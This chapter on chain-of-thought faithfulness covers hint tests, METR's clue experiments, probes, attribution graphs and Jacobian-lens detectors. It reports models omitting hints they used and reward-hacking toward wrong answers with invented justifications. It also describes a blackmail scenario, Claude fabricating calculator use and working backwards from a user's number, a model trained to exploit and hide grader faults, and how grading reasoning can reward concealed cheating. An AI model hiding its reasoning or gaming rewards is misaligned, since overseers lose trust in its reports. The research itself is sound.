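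Models also correct errors planted in their reasoning, and how easily they do so depends on the error. Xin points to a study of 13 models in which larger ones lost much less accuracy when researchers planted errors in their mathematics. Such an error usually contradicts the question, which the model can still read. To correct a false row of boxes, the model would have to redo every swap from the start without writing anything. A model can therefore depend heavily on its notes and still recover from many planted errors.

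Deleted content also reappears, so Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until none of a sentence's content remained in the rest of the text. In the blackmail scenario, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important when they were removed only once. When their content was kept out altogether, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out as important, and those about the model's own survival made almost no difference. The result for planning is partly built into the method, because a chain of thought with no plan for blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail.

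Even an answer that changes to match every edit may have causes that the text leaves out. Every edited version of a chain of thought follows the same prompt, so anything in that prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer does so in every version, and editing the text will not reveal it.

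## Testing for influences the text does not mention

To test whether something in a prompt influenced a model's answer, an experimenter has to change the prompt, not the chain of thought. The usual method is the *hint test*. The experimenter puts a clue to the answer in the prompt and checks whether the model *verbalises* the clue, that is, writes in its chain of thought that the clue influenced its answer.

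### How the hint test works

The experimenter first asks a multiple-choice question without a clue. Suppose the model picks B. The experimenter then asks the question again and adds a clue, for example that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model picks anything other than C, the clue did not have its intended effect, and the experimenter sets the case aside. If the model switches to C, the clue probably caused the change. The experimenter, or more often a second language model, then reads the chain of thought and notes whether it mentions the clue. The score is the share of these chains that mention it.

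Some answers would have changed to C even without the clue, because sampled answers vary. Reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a clue that had no effect, so counting these cases makes the model look less faithful than it is. The invented counts below show how to correct for this. The experimenter asks 1,000 four-option questions, and the clue always points to an option the model did not pick the first time.

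| What the model did after seeing the clue (invented counts) | Questions |
|---|---|
| Kept its first answer | 620 |
| Moved to the option in the clue | 300 |
| Moved to one of the other two options | 80 |

The clue doesn't explain the 80 moves to other options, so they show how much the answers drift by themselves. That is 40 moves per option. If drift is spread evenly, about 40 of the 300 moves to the clued option were also drift, and the clue caused the other 260. Suppose 130 chains of thought mention the clue. The raw rate is 130 out of 300, or 43%, and the corrected rate is 130 out of 260, or 50%. In general, with $m$ chains that mention the clue, $h$ moves to the clued option, $o$ moves to other options and $n$ options per question,

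$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{m}{h - \dfrac{o}{n-2}}$$

When the clue gives the right answer, drift tends toward that answer, because a model that tries again often gets the question right without help. METR twice asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the same 198 graduate-level science questions without clues. It got 52 wrong on the first attempt, and 16 of those right on the second. In a hypothetical version of this test, someone plants correct clues before the second attempt, 40 of the 52 wrong answers become right, and 20 of those 40 chains mention the clue. The raw rate of mention is 50%. But if 16 answers would have become right anyway, the clue may have caused only 24 of the changes, and the true rate could be as high as 83% (20 of 24).

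### The first results

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts for difficult reasoning tasks. Some prompts attributed an answer to an authority figure. Others included worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern, such as always being option A. These features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them. The study predates reasoning models, so it left open whether those models would mention such influences more often.

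In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 mention the hints they use. There were six kinds of hint: someone else's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, a visual pattern, false metadata containing the answer, grading code that revealed the answer, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Some hints were right and some were wrong. Anthropic reports that when the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

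The chains of thought that omitted a hint were much longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving hints out to keep their reasoning short. The researchers also trained an earlier version of Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting a model that relied more on its chain of thought to mention more of the hints. The rate at which it mentioned them rose at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on the science questions.

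A further experiment tested *reward hacking*, earning a reward without doing the task as intended. The researchers planted clues to wrong answers and used reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing those answers. The model learned to follow the clue on more than 99% of the prompts. In more than half of the training environments, it mentioned the clue less than 2% of the time, and it often argued for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, the question asks what increases the risk of cancer, and the clue points to fish. The model argues at length that fish increases the risk, without mentioning the clue.

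This is a more serious failure than leaving a hint out of an otherwise accurate text, because a reader would believe the argument about fish was the model's reason for its answer. But the researchers had created the incentive by repeatedly rewarding the wrong answer, whether or not the model said where that answer came from. Anthropic also points out that hints are not part of ordinary evaluations, and that the questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought.

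### Contradictions without a planted clue

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unmentioned influences without planting any. They asked a model whether one thing is larger, later or further south than another, and separately asked the same question with the two things swapped. Only one of the two correct answers is yes, so a model that gives the same answer to both questions contradicts itself.

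In one pair of questions, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro. It reasoned that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, while the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina, in the Southern Hemisphere, and it answered no. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense and again answered no. It said no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126. Someone who read only one of these texts might notice nothing wrong. Comparing them shows that the model changed its standard when the order of the names changed, though neither text mentions the order.

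The team put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points across the whole group of similar questions. And the question it got wrong more often had to be the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

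By this count, 13.49% of the pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37% for R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 0.04%, or two pairs, when it could think for up to 1,024 tokens. This is consistent with the 25% it scored in Anthropic's test, because Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all pairs, most of which produced no contradiction, while Anthropic looked only at cases in which a hint had changed the answer.

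The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation for the contradictions: a change in wording may change which facts a model recalls. If it recalls one release date for a film in answering the first question and a different date in answering the second, each text could accurately report how the model reached its answer. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain everything, because the leanings are systematic and they found traces of them in the models' activations before any reasoning began. They describe their evidence about causes as preliminary. The contradictions themselves seem reproducible, since 76% of the flagged pairs, on average, still met the criteria when the team sampled many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates.

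A reader who doubts a chain of thought can do the same check by reversing the question or reordering the options, and asking several times.

### Newer models and other kinds of clue

How often models mention a hint varies a great deal with the details of the test. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with hints that were modelled on Anthropic's and always pointed to a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models mentioned a hint after switching to the answer it suggested, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4 in one column and by a keyword search in the other, with three other models voting where the search found nothing.

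| What the hint told the model | Answers that moved | Mentioned, according to Claude | Mentioned, according to keywords and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
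| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most on the hint that gives a professor's opinion. The keyword search counted any mention of what the professor believes, whereas Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a model writes "the professor says C, but let me check" and then argues for C on other grounds, the keyword search would count the mention, but Claude could judge that the reasoning didn't depend on the hint.

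As judged by Claude, the models scored from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to size. R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate Anthropic had reported for it. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition, or the hosted version of R1 had changed. We don't know which explanation is right, so we can't treat either figure as a fixed property of R1. Young also did not correct for answers that changed by chance.

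Models may also mention a hint more often when it is wrong. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model given a correct hint can usually find a good argument for the answer, so it has less to explain.

A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in 28.6% of the final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this difference as suppression, but a short final response leaves out most of the reasoning, whether or not it mentions a hint.

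Emails, files and other material that tools return may also influence a model working as an agent. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, with clues to a user's preference. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers put the same clue either in the user's message or in a tool result. The clue either summarised the preference or consisted of raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

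The judge counted a chain of thought only if it recorded a decision to fit the answer to the preference; a mention alone was not enough. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Asking the models to name the source of all relevant information narrowed the gap between tool and user for seven models. For four of those seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models recorded the decision less often when the clue came from the user.

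Gema and colleagues tried to exclude answers that matched the preference by chance, by counting a case only if the model had not taken a side when the clue was absent. But each question had two sides, so a model that took a side for some unrelated reason would still match the clue about half the time. The overall rate of matching was between 43% and 58%. The clue may therefore not have influenced the answer in some of the cases where the written reasoning did not mention it.

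Chains of thought from models that are not trained as reasoning models can almost never mention an influence on the answer. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examined 109 chains of thought from *Tulu-3* and *OLMo-2*, two families of open models, on knowledge questions where the model followed a user who had written "I think the answer is X". A keyword search flagged two of them, but reading them showed that neither mentioned the user's guess.

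In the same experiment, the effect of writing out the reasoning depended on the type of question. With written reasoning, the version of Tulu trained by reinforcement learning gave in to the user's guess 1% of the time on arithmetic, down from 90%, but 65% of the time on knowledge questions, down from 96%. A model that derives an answer step by step can compare it with the user's guess, but it may have little to derive when the question depends on recall.

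### Clues that the model has to work out

A model can take in a hint such as "the answer is C" in a single forward pass and use it without writing anything. If a chain of thought consists of working notes, we should expect it to omit the hint. This is the main criticism of the hint test, and METR designed an experiment based on it in August 2025.

METR first repeated Anthropic's test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same results, within the margin of error. It then replaced the multiple-choice questions with 199 hard math problems whose answers are whole numbers, which makes a lucky guess very unlikely. For each model, the researchers kept only the problems it failed on all ten attempts, so a right answer after a clue almost certainly came from the clue.

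The 131 clues range from plain statements to small puzzles. One, an invented record of a change to a computer program, gives the answer as 4002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin. The line has 54 characters, so the answer is 4056. Another is an email exchange that implies the answer is 4 more than the solution to a riddle about a donkey eating pasta.

METR tested which clues a model could use without writing out its reasoning by showing it each clue without the mathematics problem and telling it to give the number immediately. The share of right answers across 100 variations of a clue is the model's *no-CoT credence* in that clue. METR calls a clue trivial if the credence is at least 99%, and says it requires a chain of thought if the credence is 1% or less. The kinds of clue METR took from Anthropic were trivial for all three models it tested (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus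 4 and Qwen3-235B).

METR's strict standard of faithfulness requires a model to acknowledge the clue. The models did not reliably do this, even when the clue was complex. A model meets the relaxed standard if it either acknowledges the clue or shows the steps of working it out. In 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought, METR found only three in which a model plausibly failed the relaxed standard. Even in those three, the model may have solved the original problem without using the clue.

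Part of this result follows from METR's choice of clues, which the models could not work out without writing something. The experiment also showed that what they wrote was almost always clear enough for the judge, OpenAI's o3, to follow. The researchers checked by hand the runs that o3 marked as unfaithful, but any failures it missed would not be in the count.

A team of expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the models obscure their steps, with little success on the hard clues. One of their prompts told the model to write like a caveman who never thinks but feels the answers from trees and stars. The model wrote out the calculation that gives 92, then claimed to have counted 92 stars. On easy clues, the prompters did get texts that failed even the relaxed standard.

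METR also tested whether an observer could tell that a model had used a clue, whether or not the chain of thought acknowledged it. This time, METR gave o3 the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the prompt containing the clue. o3 flagged 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of the runs without one. When the clues were trivial, it still detected their use about 99% of the time. A chain of thought can therefore show that the model did not solve the problem, even if it never mentions the clue.

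These rates probably overstate the detector's accuracy somewhat. The runs with clues used problems that the model could not solve, and the runs without clues used problems that it could, so o3 may have responded partly to the problem's difficulty. False alarms also matter more when the behaviour is rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, a detector with these error rates would raise about 38 false alarms for every run it correctly flagged.

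### What METR's experiment leaves open

With ordinary prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time and kept trying to solve the problem. METR therefore wrote a rather unnatural prompt that firmly told the models to use the clues. METR acknowledges that a model given such an instruction may mention a clue more readily than one that comes across it by itself.

A model can also pass the relaxed standard while giving a false account of where its numbers came from, as in METR's example of the dream. An investigator may need to know the real source.

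METR doesn't extend its conclusion to simple influences. It expects that a chain of thought may not mention that the model is considering an applicant's race or sex when reviewing a CV, or telling users what they want to hear, because neither requires much reasoning. The low rates in the original hint tests are still relevant to those behaviours.

The line between simple and complex clues also moves as models improve. Dhoot tested 11 models in 2026, in a replication of work by Emmons and colleagues on Google's Gemini models. With simple clues, every model silently moved to the suggested answer more often than it chose that answer without a clue. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With clues that required a calculation, the excess was 5 points at most. (OpenAI's API returns only summaries of the reasoning, so some of GPT-5.5's silence may come from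 the summaries.)

Dhoot then measured how much each model needed to write to work out different clues. One clue gave the answer as the remainder after multiplying two large numbers and dividing by 4. Most of the models had to write to solve it, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. The same clue can therefore test reasoning that one model has to write out and another does not. METR's three models date from 2025. GPT-6 Astra can solve many competition problems without written steps, so it would probably solve many of METR's harder clues easily.

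A model that can use a clue silently may still mention it. Across all the combinations of model and clue in this part of Dhoot's study, models that followed a clue left it out of their written reasoning less than 30% of the time, even where they could have worked it out without writing. Nobody had told them to hide the clue. Dhoot suspects that training established the habit of mentioning clues and warns that different training could remove it.

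### What an omission proves

If a clue changed the answer and the full chain of thought doesn't mention it, the text is an incomplete account of why the model gave that answer. The written steps may still be true and relevant to the answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports cases in which a hint changed a model's answer through a chain of thought that never mentioned it. For example, a hint might lead a model to start with a different fact and reason from there to a different answer. The model would have used its written steps, and the text would omit only the hint that prompted them. The paper also found that other tests judged many of the chains that the hint test had flagged as unfaithful to be faithful, including more than half in some models. It warns that the hint test can also err the other way, because a model may mention a hint that played no part in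 its decision.

Models may leave out some hints because they lack room to mention them. When the paper's researchers let models write longer answers, the share of hints mentioned rose to as much as 90% in some settings. Lack of room can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic found that chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

Anthropic's claim that models "very often hide their true thought processes" goes further than its hint test can show. To hide a hint, a model would have to represent the hint's influence on its answer and leave that influence out of the text because of who might read it. The shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right also left out the influence of position, without trying to hide it.

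An experimenter can test for concealment by changing what the model is told about who will read its reasoning. Gema and colleagues told their models that a monitoring system would review the reasoning. The gap between clues from tools and clues from users changed by at most 7 percentage points, and the direction varied between models. This is no clear sign that the models omitted clues because of the monitor, although the researchers tried only one such message. If a model regularly mentioned a clue when told that nobody would read its reasoning, and omitted it when told that someone would, that would be much better evidence of concealment than any number of omissions under a single prompt.

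## Comparing the text with the model's internal activity

Researchers who can record a model's activations can compare a chain of thought with the computation that produced it, instead of having to infer that computation from what happens when they edit the text or plant a hint. Recording activations requires access to the model's weights, so researchers must use open-weight models or work with the company that built the model.

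### Probes and attribution graphs

Activations are long lists of numbers that people can't interpret directly, so researchers train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to extract one piece of information from them. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model already leans towards an option before it starts reasoning about a multiple-choice question. The researcher records the activations at that point for thousands of questions, along with the option the model eventually chose, and trains the probe to predict the choice. If the probe also succeeds on new questions, the activations contain information about the choice, though this doesn't show that the model uses it.

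*Attribution graphs* are more open-ended than probes, which detect only what their designers chose to look for. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers first trained a replacement model, an approximate copy whose parts, called features, are easier to interpret. Each feature is active on only some inputs, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, and another might make the model more likely to name a capital city. For a given prompt and output token, the graph shows which features were active and how strongly each one raised or lowered the others. The researchers then remove the weak connections and group related features by hand.

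For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows Dallas features activating Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also shows a path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the team tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". This result is much better evidence that the model used the Texas step than finding Texas represented in its activations would be.

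### How Claude added 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 shows two routes running in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives about 92. The other finds only the last digit, using the apparently memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two routes together are enough to give the right answer.

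When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The part about the ones roughly matches the last-digit route, but the graph shows an estimate instead of a carry.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training shapes how it adds without reference to any explanation. This would produce the pattern that Nisbett and Wilson found in people, whose accounts of their own choices were about as accurate as an outsider's guess. An outsider asked how a computer program might add 36 and 59 on paper would also mention the carry.

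Claude gave this explanation after answering, so the explanation is not a chain of thought and doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is inaccurate.

Models can also explain their answers accurately afterwards. In another test, the researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, severe abdominal pain and a mild headache, and asked which other symptom to ask about. Claude suggested visual disturbances. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. In its original response, Claude went on to give preeclampsia as its reason, which agrees with the graph. A reader could not tell from the wording of the two explanations that this one was accurate and the one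 about carrying was not.

### A calculation done backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also examined reasoning that Claude wrote before its final answer. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph shows that Claude got it from the square root of 64, so the written step was accurate. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't work out directly. Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one, and the graph contains no sign of a calculation. The researchers think Claude guessed, but say the graph may be incomplete.

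In a third version, the user added that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The solution involved multiplying the cosine by 5. Claude's text gives the cosine as 0.8 and then multiplies, as if calculating forward. The graph shows that Claude worked backward from the user's answer. Features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 activated a feature for 4 ÷ 5, which produced the 0.8 that Claude presented as the cosine. A reader with a calculator could have found that the cosine is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians), but not where the 0.8 came from.

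The team checked this by suppressing the features involved, which moved Claude's response away from 0.8. They also changed the number that the user suggested. The chain of thought in the cosine problem consistently arrived at whatever number the user gave, while in the square-root problem it always arrived at the right answer, despite some second-guessing.

Changing the suggested number is enough to show that the suggestion determined the answer, and this doesn't require looking inside the model. The graph shows that Claude used the suggestion to work out the intermediate value before writing it. It doesn't show why Claude paid attention to the suggestion, because the replacement model copies the original model's attention patterns. The researchers also say that the example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about what they would find.

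### Answers that a probe can read early

An attribution graph explains one output token, whereas probes take little enough compute to run along a whole chain of thought. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes in *Reasoning Theater* to find how early a model's final answer becomes readable. They tested R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a checked version of MMLU that mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard graduate-level science questions.

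At each point in a chain of thought, the researchers predicted the model's final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations up to that point. They made the model stop and answer immediately, as in the test that cuts the text short. They also gave the text so far to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which either predicted which option the model would choose or replied that it was too early to tell.

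On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start of the chain, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of all three started low and improved gradually. The researchers compared how fast each method's accuracy rose along the chain. In the table, a value near 0 means the text and the internal evidence became more informative at about the same pace.

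| Model and questions | Gap between probe and monitor | Gap between forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The effect of difficulty is very clear for R1 and about half as strong for GPT-OSS. The researchers trained the probes on MMLU-Redux, and those for GPT-OSS in particular worked much less well on GPQA-Diamond. But poor probes don't explain the effect, because the forced answers show the same pattern without using a probe.

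Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. In one example, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one option more than 90% probability from the moment the prompt ended. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, and the probe's reading did not change.

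The measurements don't establish that the model is putting on a show for an audience, as the word "performative" suggests. The researchers point out that training that rewards only the final answer doesn't reward the model for stating its answer early or keeping its text short. The monitor's instructions also widen the gap, because they required it to treat a review of the options as neutral and to reply "N/A" if in doubt. A model that leaned towards B and then actually checked A, C and D would therefore count as performative until its text stated a preference for B.

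Still, much of the text on easy questions was not needed to reach the answer. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens.

The study also counted turning points, phrases such as "wait" and "aha" that readers tend to take as signs of a change of mind. Boppana and colleagues write that these appear "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's reading shifts a lot, but their counts show a smaller difference. In the R1 responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, about 2.0% of steps contained a turning point, compared with 4.5% in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. A turning point is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain, but models also write them when they are confident. The researchers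 found no consistent order in time either. The probe's reading tended to shift before the turning point in some cases and after it in others, and the pattern changed with the size of the window they used.

### A step-by-step measurement

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the timing of answers more widely, across nine open-weight models and seven sets of reasoning problems. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output stage to the activations of earlier layers, as if the model had to produce a token from there. If this gave the correct answer a probability above 30%, they treated the model as internally committed to it. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. On average, the internal measure and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps.

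Confabulated steps, as the paper calls them, were by far the most common type of mismatch between the text and the model's internal activity, accounting for 58.0% of the 168,302 detected. The researchers interpret these as steps the model writes after it has settled on an answer.

The data support this interpretation less well than the headline suggests. A step counts as confabulated if the text and the internal reading disagree and the internal reading barely changes. A step could also meet these criteria if the text has already stated the answer and the logit lens fails to detect it. The paper has a separate category for when the model commits internally to an answer at least two steps before the text gives it, and 85% of the confabulated steps occurred without such an early commitment. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect an early commitment to a wrong one.

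The scores vary in ways that are hard to explain as differences in reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, agreement was 89.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 19.3% for the 14-billion version and 89.7% for the 32-billion version. The low score seems more likely to come from some detail that affects the measure, such as how a model formats its answer, than from the 14-billion version alone deciding at a different time than its text suggests.

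An editing test gives better evidence that some of this text was unnecessary. When the researchers replaced the text of steps that fitted only the confabulated category, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps lowered accuracy more.

Li, Yang and colleagues also found that agreement tended to be lowest where writing a chain of thought improved accuracy most. This seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues, who found that text and activations moved together on questions that needed reasoning. But the correlation is moderate (−0.42) and depends heavily on one set of planning problems, ProsQA. If the models had really settled the ProsQA answers at the start, writing should not have helped them so much. The results from R1 are better evidence about difficulty, because forced answers and activations give the same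 result.

### Putting activations into words

Researchers have to decide in advance what to test for with a probe, and attribution graphs take a lot of work to interpret. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a method that translates activations into words from the model's vocabulary, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026), which applies the method, the method looks for information that a model doesn't output but could if asked. "Verbalizable" therefore describes what the model could put into words, whereas "verbalise" in the hint tests referred to what it had put into words.

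The method uses a Jacobian, a table that shows how much each output of a calculation changes when you slightly change each input. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and let $L$ be the last layer. Averaged over many texts and positions, the table for layer $\ell$ is

$$J_\ell = \text{average of} \sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The sum includes later tokens, so the table captures how the current activations affect both the next token and the ones after it. Combining the table with the model's output stage gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. If the activations point strongly in the direction for "four", the model is disposed to write "four" at some point. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes ranking all the tokens by how well they match the activations, or finding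 a small set of tokens that together approximately reproduce them.

This method, known as the Jacobian lens or J-lens, makes unwritten content much easier to examine, but its design limits what it can show. It shows an average tendency, which may not hold for the text at hand. It also produces a list of words without the relations between them. In the cosine problem, it might show "four", "five" and "divide", but a reader would still have to find out that the 4 came from the user and that the division came before the cosine. It may also miss anything the model uses but can't report, which seems to include the model's rough estimate of 36 + 59.

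In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues used the lens to build a detector of unfaithful chains of thought (*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*). They took pairs of chains for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, and found the words whose directions best separated the two at each layer and stage of the reasoning. A simple classifier then labelled new chains based on how strongly the activations matched these words and how the match changed as the reasoning progressed.

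The classifier's balanced accuracy with Qwen3-4B averaged 74.9% across five sets of chains. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing gives 50%. The best competing method averaged 65.5%. The classifier's results ranged from 64.1% on biomedical questions to 85.2% on BonaFide, a collection of chains from hint tests. On BonaFide, words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" matched the activations more strongly in faithful chains than in unfaithful ones.

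However, most of these activations come from a different model than the one that wrote the chain. Wang and colleagues fed each question and finished chain to Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B and recorded that model's activations as it processed them. The BonaFide chains came from ten models, and those in the other sets came from four, including Llama-3.1-8B and commercial models such as GPT-4o-mini. The detector may pick up patterns that people overlook, but it can't reveal a step that the original model left unwritten unless the model processing the chain would take the same step.

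The labels are also a problem. BonaFide counts a chain that followed a misleading hint as faithful if it acknowledges the hint, which anyone with the prompt can check by reading. Expert annotators labeled the other four sets, and Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people who judge an explanation by reading it can assess only its plausibility. The classifier's success on those sets shows that it can predict the annotators' judgments, which may differ from what happened inside the model. The language-model judges it beat had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so a more capable judge might do as well from the text alone.

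### Present, used and final

A model may fail to use information that a probe can detect. Pan and colleagues describe a study of Llama 2 models on questions that chain two facts together. The models reliably recalled the intermediate person or thing, but often failed to apply it to the second part of the question. A probe would have detected that intermediate result, but this would not have proved that the model was reasoning in two steps.

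A powerful probe may also compute some of the answer itself. Boppana and colleagues' probe, which could combine information from every token so far, was right 88% of the time on MMLU-Redux. A probe that used a single token was right only 32% of the time, close to guessing. To show that the stronger probe was only reading information, they trained an identical one on random labels, and it did no better than chance. This doesn't rule out that the probe computed some of the answer, because no probe, however powerful, can learn to predict a model's answers from random labels. The forced answers are better evidence because they show that the model itself could already give the answer.

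To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes accordingly, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas. Li, Yang and colleagues removed the direction for the answer token from the activations. In one case, this changed whether the answer was right in 55% of problems. That figure may be too high, because they tried four strengths and reported the one with the largest effect. A strong enough intervention can also disrupt other parts of the computation.

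Even a leaning that the model does use may change later. In another example, R1 had to work out what a line of code prints in Python 3. After R1 had considered each option, the probe gave a 90% probability to the answer that would be right in Python 2. At the 38th step, R1 turned to the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe moved to another answer. If the researchers had stopped at the 90% reading, they would have called the rest of the chain performative, although it changed the answer. Du and colleagues found something similar by resampling a small Qwen3 model in its reasoning mode. The wrong answer it eventually gave was likely from the first step onward in only about 12% of its wrong responses.

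Attribution graphs come closest to showing how a model used its information, but Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's computation. The researchers warn that their method would very probably miss computation that matters for safety, so a graph with no sign of a problem is weak evidence that the model has none.

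A positive finding is much stronger evidence. In one experiment, the researchers studied a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit known faults in the system that graded its answers, and to hide this. Features for those faults were active in all 100 short conversations they tried. The faulty grader was supposed to favour poems that included a verse about the poem itself, and suppressing the features cut the probability that the model would add such a verse unrequested from about 48% to 12%. The model would not have admitted this motive if asked. But the researchers already knew what it had been trained to hide, which helped them recognise the features.

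In an ordinary investigation, researchers don't know in advance what to look for, and the text is often their best source of ideas. Reading it is also much faster than analyzing a graph. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained researcher needs one to two hours to get a clear overall picture from a graph, and more time to validate it. A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, so no one can check every token this way. The cosine problem was manageable because the researchers could see from the text which number to investigate, so they needed a graph only for that number.

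## How training and architecture change what gets written

Results from hint tests and probes apply to the model tested. A developer who trains the next model differently or connects its layers differently can get different results, even if the new model's reasoning reads much like the old one's. Before relying on a chain of thought, a reader should find out whether the model's reasoning text was graded during training, which earlier models' output it learned from, how much computation its layers can do between tokens, and how easily it can alter its reasoning when told to.

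### When a grader reads the reasoning

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but for many tasks developers use another model, a grader, to score the output. If the grader's input includes the chain of thought, what the model being trained writes there affects its reward.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task that is too hard for it. In eight, it works honestly and fails. In the other eight, it cheats and passes, and in four of those it writes in its chain of thought that it is cheating. A pass earns 1 point and a failure 0. A grader that reads the reasoning takes off half a point if the model admits to cheating. The table gives each attempt's score relative to the group, using DeepSeek's formula from the first section.

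| Attempt (invented example) | Number | Score if the grader sees only the result | Score if it also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, failed | 8 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| Cheated and wrote about it | 4 | +1.00 | +0.30 |
| Cheated without writing about it | 4 | +1.00 | +1.51 |

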